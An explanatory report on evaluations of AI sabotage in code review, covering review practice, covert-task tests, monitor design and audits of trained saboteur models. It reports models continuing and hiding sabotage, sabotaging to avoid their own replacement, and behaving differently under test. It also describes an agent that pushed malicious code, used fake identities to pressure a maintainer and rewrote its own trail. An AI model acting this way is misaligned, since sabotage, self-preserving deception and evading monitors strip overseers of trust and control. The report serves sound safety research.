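# Measuring whether AI models can write harmful code that passes review

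## Code review and the flaws it should catch

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it is added. Software teams use review to find defects, keep their code consistent and spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. AI models now write much of the code that goes through review, which gives the companies that build them another reason to care about it. A model might sabotage its work, acting deliberately and covertly against the people it works for, for example by hiding a harmful defect in an ordinary software change. Several evaluations measure whether a model can do this without the reviewer noticing. Interpreting their results requires knowing what review involves and what it normally finds.

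### From author to merge

Developers keep a program in a repository, a shared store that records every version of the code. To change the program, an author edits a copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. The author or a software tool then picks one or more reviewers, as *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes. Reviewers read and comment on the changed lines, the author answers and revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

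Automated checks often run before a person reviews the code. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022) describes a process in which static analysis (software that examines code without running it) checks each submission for errors, and only changes that pass go to a reviewer. According to *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), automated regression tests typically run after a revision to confirm that existing functions still work, and the cycle repeats until the change is merged.

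A project's settings determine how strictly it enforces code review. GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, lists the options in its documentation page *About protected branches*. A project can require a certain number of approvals and a pass on chosen automated checks. It can also cancel an approval when the author adds new code, or require someone other than the last contributor to approve the final version. By default, administrators can bypass all these rules. Passing review can therefore mean quite different things in different repositories.

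Each step misses some flaws. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Static analysers quickly find common defects that match predefined patterns, as *The Right Prompts for the Job* (2023) notes, but they miss defects for which nobody wrote a pattern. Tests check whether the program behaves as somebody expected in particular cases and give no information about other cases. Merging adds only a check for conflicts, if the project reruns its tests against the newest version of the code. The human reviewer has to judge whether the change does what it should and nothing else. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers to leave routine matters to automated tools, to read every changed line, and to concentrate on the logic, the tests and the design.

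In practice, only about 1% of human reviewers' comments address security, according to research surveyed in *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024). This figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch security problems, since most changes may contain none. But it is consistent with two older Microsoft studies that *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites. One found that comments mostly concern style, small improvements and questions about intent, and the other concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors of logic.

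### More code than people can read

AI agents put pressure on human code review. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until it has finished a task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

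*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of code review under such conditions, following 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the period the firm produced about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only one and a half times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a written comment. The share of pull requests with such a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without one stayed at around half.

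The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such counts miss many defects. The counts are even weaker evidence about sabotage, because people undo a change after somebody notices a problem, and a flaw that nobody notices is never counted.

In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, Newman and colleagues found that 56% of those who answered the question thought keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% thought it had become easier. Respondents also said, by 47% to 19%, that they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, and by 40% to 26% that they more often meet code that is subtly incorrect. In interviews for the same study, reviewers said they used to adjust their scrutiny to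 the author's track record, but this is of little use when they cannot know how far the author engaged with the code. These are perceptions at one firm, though *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, also found that AI-authored pull requests add to reviewers' workload.

An obvious remedy is to have models review code too, and this is already common. GitHub reported in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) that its AI reviewer, Copilot, performs more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. But Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble with review volume, although most users thought it made their reviews better and faster. After projects adopted Copilot as a reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests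 and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

### The argument for replacing human inspection

Some organisations have concluded that people should stop reading code. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that humans must not review code. They also cite guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project that require human review of every pull request.

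Monperrus argues that agents should replace humans as mandatory reviewers because they can already serve every purpose of review more cheaply. An agent can read the whole file, its history and the test suite along with the changed lines, and it can write and test a fix. Monperrus considers mandatory human review of AI-written code unworkable. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing subtle errors, and the human approves them because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. The review queue also grows as coding gets faster. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and the benefit of that time shrinks as agents improve. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and would call in a person when that agent is uncertain, when the change is high-risk or architecturally novel, or when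 regulation requires a named human.

The paper answers five objections:

- Models miss defects, and may approve silently where a doubtful human would speak up. Monperrus proposes several agents built on different models, which must agree before a change passes, and training that teaches reviewing models to abstain when unsure.
- A model that reviews code from its own family may share the blind spots that produced the errors. The answer is to use specialised security models for that part of the review.
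- An attacker can plant text in the code that manipulates the reviewing model, an attack known as prompt injection. Here Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves the problem and asks organisations to treat it as a serious threat.
- Architectural judgement requires people. Monperrus replies that it belongs in design documents and dedicated reviews, since line-by-line inspection rarely supplies it anyway.
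- Ethical and legal accountability requires people too. The reply is that this scrutiny belongs in the setting of requirements and in monitoring after release, with humans deciding the cases that agents flag.

The argument against human review is supported by the figures from He and colleagues, but the case for replacing it with automated review is weaker. The paper reports no new experiment, and its most striking evidence is about writing code, not reviewing it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, the success rate of agents rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. How many vulnerabilities automated reviewers catch needs to be measured separately. More important for sabotage, none of the five objections concerns a coding agent that plants a defect on purpose. Agreement among several reviewing models is a reasonable guard against accidental defects, because these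 occur in random places and different models miss different things. It is a weaker guard against a saboteur, who could put the defect where all the models are likely to miss it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose the opposite response to the same overload. They argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, so independent auditors should question the people responsible for selected pieces of AI research, without AI assistance, and the work should stop if nobody can explain it.

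### Vulnerabilities, backdoors and disguised flaws

The words for harmful defects differ mainly in what they imply about intent. "Vulnerability" implies nothing about it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system or its controls that a threat could exploit or trigger, so the term covers both honest mistakes and planted flaws.

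"Backdoor" is a looser word. NIST's *backdoor* entry describes an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, without specifying intent. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on automated detection, is stricter and requires a hidden mechanism that developers build to give undue privileges to those who know about it. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, complained that the term had no rigorous definition. They also observed that people still found the vast majority of real backdoors by laborious manual analysis, and seven years later *ROSA* still described automated detection as limited. From here on, "backdoor" means a hidden, deliberately built way into a system.

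A disguised flaw is a harmful defect that its author deliberately writes to look like ordinary code. It might let an attacker into a system, but it could also corrupt a result or disable a safeguard. Some backdoors are not disguised flaws, because their authors don't try to make them look like normal code. The closest established term is "bugdoor", which *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a security report from GitHub, uses for backdoors disguised as bugs.

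The GitHub report adds that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from an ordinary programming mistake, so investigators have to infer intent from other signs. The most obvious sign is an attacker gaining access to the repository, usually through a stolen account. That sign is absent with an AI agent, because its owner gave it access to do the work. A reviewer does not need to determine intent, because rejecting a change for its defect prevents the harm whether or not the defect was deliberate. Intent matters afterwards, when people must decide whether to keep trusting the author.

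### Counting what a reviewer catches

A change is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four outcomes. Suppose an evaluator hands a reviewer 250 pull requests, 50 of them harmful:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful changes | 40 caught | 10 missed |
| 200 harmless changes | 10 false alarms | 190 correctly passed |

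The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. Neither rate means much alone, because a useless reviewer can get a perfect detection rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. When sabotage is rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most flagged cases are harmless.

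Many reviewers, especially AI models, can give each change a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. Someone must then choose the score above which a change is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful changes but also raises more false alarms. GitHub describes a similar tradeoff for Copilot, which makes no comment in 29% of its reviews because the company considers silence better than unhelpful comments.

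AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless changes across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a reviewer rates a random harmful change as more suspicious than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, if three harmful changes score 9, 6 and 3, and four harmless ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1, there are twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless change. The 9 is higher than all four harmless scores, the 6 is higher than three and the 3 is higher than two, so the harmful change scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

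AUROC summarizes all thresholds in one number, so it can hide how a reviewer performs at the threshold a team uses. Suppose another reviewer gives the harmful changes scores of 9, 8 and 7, and the harmless ones 10, 3, 2 and 1. Each harmful change outscores three of the four harmless ones, so the AUROC is again 0.75. If the team can tolerate no false alarms, the earlier reviewer catches one of the three harmful changes, with the threshold at 8, while this one catches none, because a harmless change got the highest score. If the team accepts one false alarm, the earlier reviewer catches two and this one catches all three.

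All these measures describe the reviewer, but a sabotage test has to use the same outcomes to measure the model that wrote the code. If a model wrote the 50 harmful changes in the table, 10 of them, or 20%, got through. If a hurried reviewer flagged only five of the same changes, 90% would get through. A score for disguising flaws therefore always depends on both the model and the reviewer. Interpreting the score requires comparing the reviewer in the test with whoever, or whatever, reads the model's code in actual use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests ended up with no human reader.

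## How disguising a flaw differs from exploiting one, careless coding and intent

AI developers routinely test how well their models can break into software, and researchers have counted vulnerabilities in AI-written code for years. Neither measurement shows whether a model can get a deliberate defect past a reviewer, or whether it would try without being told to.

### Attacks that work and flaws that pass

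An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the software's owner never allowed, such as running an attacker's commands. Evaluators can score exploits automatically by running them against the vulnerable program and checking the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, reports several such tests. In ExploitBench, the model gets 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patches that fix them, and has to build an exploit for each. Automatic checks award up to 16 points per vulnerability for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. If the model stops early, the test software prompts it to continue.

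A disguised flaw must also get past a reviewer. In a covert-task test, the model does an ordinary main task and a hidden, harmful side task while a reviewer watches. The stealth success rate is the share of attempts in which the model completes the side task without being flagged. The model also gets less feedback than an exploit writer, who can run an attack, see it fail and try again. In Anthropic's version, a second model, the monitor, scores the full record of the work, so the model under test cannot see the verdict and adjust.

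The system card has both kinds of result for Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained as of June 2026. On ExploitBench, it earned 78% of the available marks, compared with 69% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and 40% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a test with Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The three were much closer on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, Mythos Preview 83.1% and Opus 4.8 78.1%. Mythos 5's big advantage over Opus 4.8 was therefore in turning bugs into working attacks.

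Mythos 5 had no such advantage in hiding its work. Anthropic ran 24 tasks from SHADE-Arena, a covert-task test. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos 5's stealth success rate was near zero, about the same as for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It attempted the side task in nearly every run, but it mentioned the task where the monitor could see it, despite instructions not to. When the monitor saw only the visible outputs, Mythos 5 succeeded in 14.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 15.5%, the highest score on the test. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a second test, set in high-stakes software environments, Mythos 5 did about as badly as recent Opus and Sonnet models and worse than Mythos Preview, and it never succeeded under one of the two monitor settings.

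In Anthropic's tests, skill at writing exploits did not predict stealth. Mythos 5 wrote working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8 but was no harder to catch on Minimal-LinuxBench than recent Opus models. Part of the explanation is that the lowest scores reflect how the model reasons much more than how well it codes. An automated search for a better prompt raised the SHADE-Arena rate with visible reasoning from near zero to 9.2% without changing the model. Such efforts to bring out a model's full ability are called elicitation. Anthropic concludes that the original score understated what Mythos 5 can do.

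The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead found Mythos 5 better than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 at completing harmful side tasks undetected, according to results reprinted in the system card. Against a weak monitor that judged only the model's actions, Mythos 5 completed more than 60% of the side tasks, and the monitor's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than guessing. A stronger monitor did substantially better but still missed some cases. Anthropic thinks differences in the tasks and monitoring most likely explain the disagreement. AISI also cautions that it used simple tasks and made only limited efforts to bring out the full ability of the model or the monitors.

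With so few models and two conflicting rankings, nobody can say how closely the two skills are related. General ability probably contributes to both. But a developer who wants to know how well a model can hide harmful work has to test that directly, preferably against the reviewer they use.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody intended

Ordinary carelessness can explain most of the vulnerabilities in AI-written code. In a benchmark of real-world tasks, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that otherwise worked correctly. An early study of GitHub's Copilot, cited in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of completions in security-relevant scenarios. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the second study covered only security-relevant scenarios, so neither figure is an estimate for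 everyday code today.

One cause is that people often leave security requirements unstated. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared the working records of coding agents and found that the insecure agent was less likely to plan, write and test code for such requirements. Another possible cause is that coding agents imitate existing code. They read much of a project before adding to it, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that if they follow a vulnerable pattern, they can reproduce old flaws in new code.

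Whether humans write safer code than AI models is still disputed. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, contrast two earlier experiments. In one, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. In the other, a randomised trial with novice programmers, using the assistant did not make the code less secure. Egli and Balebako blame much of the confusion in this field on unequal conditions, such as giving models and humans different instructions or a different number of attempts. They propose giving both the same exercises, running the results in identical environments, and checking security only in programs that produce the right answer.

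They tried this with 13 Python exercises and five OpenAI models, asking each model for 60 solutions to each exercise. Of the 3,900 planned solutions, 3,832 could be run and 2,615 gave the right answer. A static analyser found too few security problems in these to support firm conclusions. The problems it did find clustered by exercise more than by model, and the human solutions seemed to contain similar ones. Most of the human solutions came from a single website or from high-ranking entrants in a programming contest, so they do not represent typical developers. The clustering still matters when looking for sabotage, because one model's code may have more flaws than another's simply because its tasks were harder.

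Reviewers seem to be wary of agents' work on security. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular GitHub repositories and confirmed by hand that 1,293 were mainly meant to prevent or fix a security problem. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those that had been closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of security pull requests by human authors in the same repositories. The median time to a decision was almost four hours for the agents' security pull requests and about seven minutes for their other ones.

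Much of the gap in merge rates between the agents' security pull requests and their other pull requests comes from size. Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a rough measure of size and found no significant difference in merge rates between the two groups when descriptions were short or medium. Among pull requests with the longest descriptions, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the others. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the remaining difference, along with the extra comments and review time, as heightened scrutiny.

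However, a low merge rate does not show that reviewers are catching vulnerabilities, and Siddiq and colleagues did not measure how many of the changes contained one. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) looked for weaknesses in agents' security patches and found the same few types repeatedly. Maintainers had merged many of the patches anyway, while rejecting others over minor issues. Reviewers thus let through flaws that nobody had tried to hide.

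### Inferring intent from a flaw

Accidental flaws are so common that finding a flaw is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose ordinary models leave a certain flaw in 40% of tasks, and a saboteur would leave it in all of them. Finding the flaw multiplies the odds of sabotage by 2.5, the ratio of the two rates (1 / 0.4). An auditor who put the chance of sabotage at 1% should now put it at about 2.5%. A flaw that careless authors almost never produce would be much stronger evidence, but a disguised flaw is written to look ordinary.

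Evidence of intent can build up over many tasks. If the model left the flaw in each of ten independent tasks, the odds of sabotage would grow about 9,500-fold and the auditor could be 99% sure of it. Real cases are harder because tasks that invite the same mistake are not independent, and a model that sabotaged only one task in a hundred would hardly change its average flaw rate.

In an experiment at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two benign ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). When they asked a grading model to look for any flaw that could indicate sabotage, it found some in the benign models too. When they asked it to count only clear signals, such as an open statement of intent or destructive actions that no mistake could explain, it found none in the benign models. The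 stricter standard avoided false accusations, but it would miss a saboteur whose work always looked like honest error.

A model's actions around the code can reveal more about its intent than the code itself. In late July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off some of the developer's safety filters, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone publicly challenged the pull request, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

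That behaviour leaves little doubt that the agent meant to get harmful code approved, but AISI cannot yet tell when the agent knew it was acting in the real world or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The incident falls outside the definition of sabotage used here because the agent was pursuing the task AISI had set and its targets were outsiders.

### Testing what models do unasked

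Covert-task tests include instructions to do harm, so they measure capability, which is what a model can do when asked. Capability can differ widely from propensity, which is what a model tends to do unasked. Mythos 5 attempted the harmful side task in nearly every SHADE-Arena run, where it was instructed to do so. In AISI's tests without such instructions, which Anthropic also reports, it never sabotaged the work.

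AISI's tests cast the model as a research agent inside an AI company. The company asks for help with AI safety research, such as producing training data that will change how a future model behaves, and the model has opportunities to do the job badly on purpose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the tests. A second model plays the users and generates the software tools' output. The evaluators vary the purpose and method of the research, whether the model works alone, and whether the research threatens to change or replace the model itself. The evaluators found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5 or three Claude models. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people checked a sample of these and found only false alarms.

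AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* expanded the set to 297 scenarios and tested four newer Claude models, again finding no spontaneous sabotage. This is stronger evidence against frequent sabotage than against rare sabotage. If each scenario were one independent trial, a model that sabotaged 1% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no sabotage in all 297. A company that gives a model many thousands of tasks would have reason to care about a rate that low.

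AISI also tested whether a model would correct or actively continue sabotage that was already under way. It used another model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then put this into the tested model's history as if it were that model's own work. The table combines results from AISI's own account and Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

| Model | Continued sabotage, first round | Continued sabotage, June 2026 |
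|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | not tested | 1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
| Mythos 5 | not tested | 14% |

The figure for Mythos Preview fell from 7% to 2% between the rounds. AISI tested a pre-release version the first time and the released version the second time, and it made its simulated environments more realistic in between, so the numbers depend on details of the test. In the June round, when Mythos 5 continued sabotage after a history that included reasoning about the sabotage, its output hid what its reasoning revealed in 69% of cases, compared with 68% for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.8.

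It is hard to know how much this matters in practice. A model may never encounter such a history in real use, though it could inherit one from another model working on the same project. AISI considers it possible, but unproven, that models which continue sabotage are also more likely to start it in situations the tests do not cover.

Google DeepMind built a test that gave models stronger incentives to sabotage. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) ran Gemini models through 17 simulated scenarios, and the models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of runs. The rate reached 8% with a more aggressive auditing model, according to the team's own account, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. These figures do not show that Gemini is more prone to sabotage than Claude, because AISI used different scenarios and a different standard of judgement.

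Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to overeagerness, where the models played along with a fictional role or pursued their assigned goal too hard. In one scenario, the model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing that model, and removing this threat reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. More generally, making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero.

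In the discussion below the team's account, a researcher who worked on the project argued that if a few phrases can set off sabotage, that is effectively a misalignment problem, because people will not manage to avoid every such phrase in real use. The researcher therefore rejected the conclusion that the scenarios caused the misbehaviour and the models are fine. Studying the triggers is still worthwhile because it helps to distinguish a persistent drive from sporadic lapses. The researcher's view seems right for deciding how to deploy a model. But a lapse that depends on wording is less worrying than a stable aim to deceive, because a model with such an aim would look for opportunities by itself.

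The same team also built tests from real code in Google's internal alignment research projects, without planting any vulnerabilities. While doing an ordinary task, the model had a chance to weaken a safeguard, such as software that monitors models like itself. A well-behaved model would have no reason to do this. From both sets of tests, the team concluded that current Gemini models do not appear to be coherently misaligned, although prompts can push them into sophisticated scheming.

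All these results are open to doubt because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model could pass by behaving well only when it suspects a test. In the June round, Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of a test during the unprompted scenarios. But when AISI showed it pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, it identified the imitation 84% of the time. The Gram team regards such comparisons as an upper bound on how well a model can spot a test, because the task is much easier when the model is told that one of two records is a test. Gemini models usually behaved better when they recognised a test, but they sometimes misbehaved because they thought they were supposed to show that they could deceive.

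### Auditing known saboteurs

A test that finds no sabotage is informative only if it would have found sabotage had there been any. Souly and colleagues had trouble tuning their automated grader because they had no confirmed cases to tune it on. Anthropic has a practical interest in this question because its risk reports cite the audits it performs before releasing a model. Treutlein and colleagues trained three saboteurs, which made it possible to check whether a light version of such an audit works.

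The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. To make each of the three saboteurs, they instructed this model to sabotage tasks drawn from real use inside the company, then removed the instructions and trained it on the resulting responses. They also trained one saboteur on invented documents that gave it a motive. The saboteurs were overt, meaning they were not trained to evade an audit. For the audit, an automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which was which.

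The researcher classified all five models correctly, with over 97% confidence that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company and less than 50% for each benign model. The sample is small, and coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32. But the researcher's stated confidence and the explicit examples of sabotage they found make luck unlikely.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one saboteur, the model trained to do as much damage as possible. It had usually recognised sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall report. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which hid the difference between the saboteurs and the benign models. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein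 and colleagues note that the automated scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

The saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful one would be, because they sometimes stated their goal in their private reasoning and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only makes what look like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. An auditor might then have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their automated agents do effectively.

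## How covert-task tests are built

In a covert-task test, the evaluator instructs the model to commit sabotage and knows which runs contain it, so there is no need to infer intent. The test measures whether a reviewer who lacks this information can identify the sabotaged runs.

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assesses Claude Opus 4, summarises the basic design. SHADE-Arena gives the model software tools, a main task and a side task. The monitor, then the slightly older Claude Sonnet 3.7, rates how suspicious the run is from 0 to 100. The model succeeds if it completes the side task and the rating stays below 30. Anthropic chose this threshold to keep the false alarm rate under 1%.

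### The main task and the side task

The main task gives the model an ordinary reason to run commands and change files, so a reviewer can't detect the covert task from that activity alone. The reviewer can also judge the model's actions against the main task, since any unrelated action needs an explanation.

Evaluators choose the harm in advance when they set the side task, so they can write a check for it before running the test. In tests of unprompted sabotage, such as AISI's, a model might do damage in ways nobody anticipated, so a grader has to judge each run.

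A model may fail a harmful side task because it hides its work poorly, because it cannot carry out the attack, or because it refuses. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published SHUSHCAST, a prototype test that partly separates these causes. Seven of its nine side tasks are harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, but they still require the model to do something the reviewer does not expect, which METR treats as a proxy for sabotage. The other two are installing software with a known vulnerability and running a tool that looks for weaknesses in the machine. OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused these two, so a test made up entirely of such tasks would have made its refusals look like an inability to evade a monitor.

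Harmless side tasks also have a drawback, because a monitor might notice one and reasonably let it pass. METR therefore instructs its monitors to look for any unassigned task, harmful or not, whereas a company's own monitor would mainly look for harm. Even with this instruction, some of METR's monitors accurately described an unrelated action and then rated the run as innocent.

### The instruction and the honest runs

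Because the model is told to complete both tasks unnoticed, the test measures capability, apart from refusals. The instructions can also make failures easier to interpret. When Anthropic gives the model no private space for reasoning, it tells the model that the monitor will read everything the model writes. If the model still mentions its side task, the reason can't be that it didn't know about the monitor.

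The wording of the prompt affects the result because the model has to complete the harmful side task without getting caught. A model scores zero if it is caught, but also if it is so cautious that it never attempts the task. Anthropic found this balance hard to tune in 2025, so its low scores may partly reflect weak elicitation.

Evaluators also need honest runs, in which the model receives only the main task, to measure how often the reviewer suspects innocent work. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting sabotage, uses both kinds of run, with and without a hidden side task.

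For each combination of agent and monitor, METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of honest runs. With 120 honest runs, only about six determine the threshold. METR estimates that without this source of error, the uncertainty intervals around its results would be at most about 10 percentage points wide, but they reach about 50 points in the worst cases. A stricter limit on false alarms makes the problem worse, since at a 1% rate an evaluator would need about 600 honest runs for six of them to determine the threshold.

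METR's monitors may flag 5% of honest runs and Anthropic's 2025 monitor fewer than 1%, so their detection rates are not directly comparable.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the main task and a record of the model's actions and their results, but not the instruction to do the side task. Evaluators also decide whether to show the reviewer the model's reasoning, the text many models write before they act or answer. Anthropic calls this text extended thinking. Its 2025 report compares three arrangements, including one with a hidden scratchpad, where the model can write notes that the reviewer cannot see. The table gives the stealth success rate for each.

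| Arrangement | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking, which the monitor reads | 11% | 0% |
| No extended thinking, but a hidden scratchpad | 16% | 26% |
| Neither | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 was a better saboteur than Sonnet 3.7 in two of the three arrangements and a worse one in the third. It completed more side tasks, but it consistently mentioned the side task in its extended thinking despite clear instructions not to. A single stealth score would have hidden this difference. Anthropic considers the hidden scratchpad artificially easy for the model, because its own monitors can read models' reasoning as they work. The hidden scratchpad is more relevant to reviewers who see only finished work, and it suggests what might happen if models learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning.

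By September 2026, Anthropic had replaced the SHADE-Arena monitor with Claude Opus 4.8 and gave it the instructions the company uses to monitor its internal agents. This makes the test a better guide to Anthropic's current safeguards, but it also makes scores from 2025 and 2026 not comparable.

In both versions the monitor judges the whole run after it has ended. The monitors in *Telling FIBS* instead read the record up to a particular step, without the model's reasoning, and judge that step. This can show whether a monitor would detect sabotage in time to interrupt it. Detecting a leaked password at the end of a run may be too late, but a pull request can still be rejected then.

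### Checking whether the harm occurred

A stealth success requires a completed side task, because otherwise a model could earn a perfect score by doing nothing harmful. Evaluators can check completion with a program that inspects the result or by asking a person or model to judge the record.

The case for running a program comes from research on accidental harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents benign tasks that they might complete in a damaging way, for example by deleting unrelated files. Each task has two automated tests, which the agent never sees. When the agent finishes, one test checks whether it did the task and the other checks whether a specific harm occurred. The researchers call it a harmful success when the agent did the task and the harm occurred.

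Chen and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding judges at this stage. Judging every record is expensive and must be repeated for each new model. Complete records are not always available. Verdicts can also change whenever someone updates the judging model or its instructions, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce them.

On the finished benchmark, leading agents completed 95% of the tasks but only 37% without causing the specified harm. Completing the main task is therefore weak evidence that an agent avoided harmful side effects. Chen and colleagues searched for tasks on which other agents had already caused damage, so these figures do not estimate how often agents cause damage in everyday use.

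An automated harm test detects only the harm its author had in mind, and a badly written one can count safe behaviour as harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore had judging models rate 1,046 candidate tasks while building the benchmark, and kept the 150 with the highest ratings. The criteria included whether the harm test triggers exactly when the harm is present. Judgement is used only at this stage, and every model evaluated later is scored with the same fixed tests.

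*Telling FIBS* uses a judging model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to label which of the agent's steps serve the main task and which serve the side task. The first step that serves the side task marks the start of the sabotage. A program that inspects the finished files could show that the harm occurred, but not when the agent began working towards it.

Tests also need to check whether the model completes the main task. Anthropic's 2025 definition of success and METR's do not require this, so a model could neglect its assigned work and still succeed, provided the monitor raised no alarm. In software development, a pull request that does not accomplish its task may never be merged, in which case a flaw in it would do no harm. Chen and colleagues' definition is closer to the danger that code review has to guard against because it requires both the completed task and the harm.

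Covert-task tests have so many parts that evaluators can easily make mistakes. Anthropic privately told METR that its SHADE-Arena runs for Claude Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's score, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

### Measuring agents and monitors together

METR's prototype uses many models both as agents and as monitors. The six main tasks range from looking up an election result on Wikipedia to completing a machine-learning exercise that would take a person several hours. The side tasks would take a person from about ten seconds to two hours. Each monitor estimates the probability that the agent pursued something other than its assigned task, and METR counts how often the agent completes the side task without being flagged.

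METR compared these results with each model's time horizon, a measure of general ability. The time horizon is roughly how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Models with longer time horizons were better at catching side tasks and at doing them undetected. When the monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's predicted fairly well how often the agent escaped detection. A company that upgrades its coding agents but keeps an old monitor would therefore probably miss more side tasks. METR found no convincing link between the length of a task and the difficulty of monitoring it, though it had too few tasks to rule one out.

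The prototype also measured how much the agent's reasoning helps a monitor. METR counted only runs in which the agent had completed the side task, and averaged the detection rates of the different monitors:

| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
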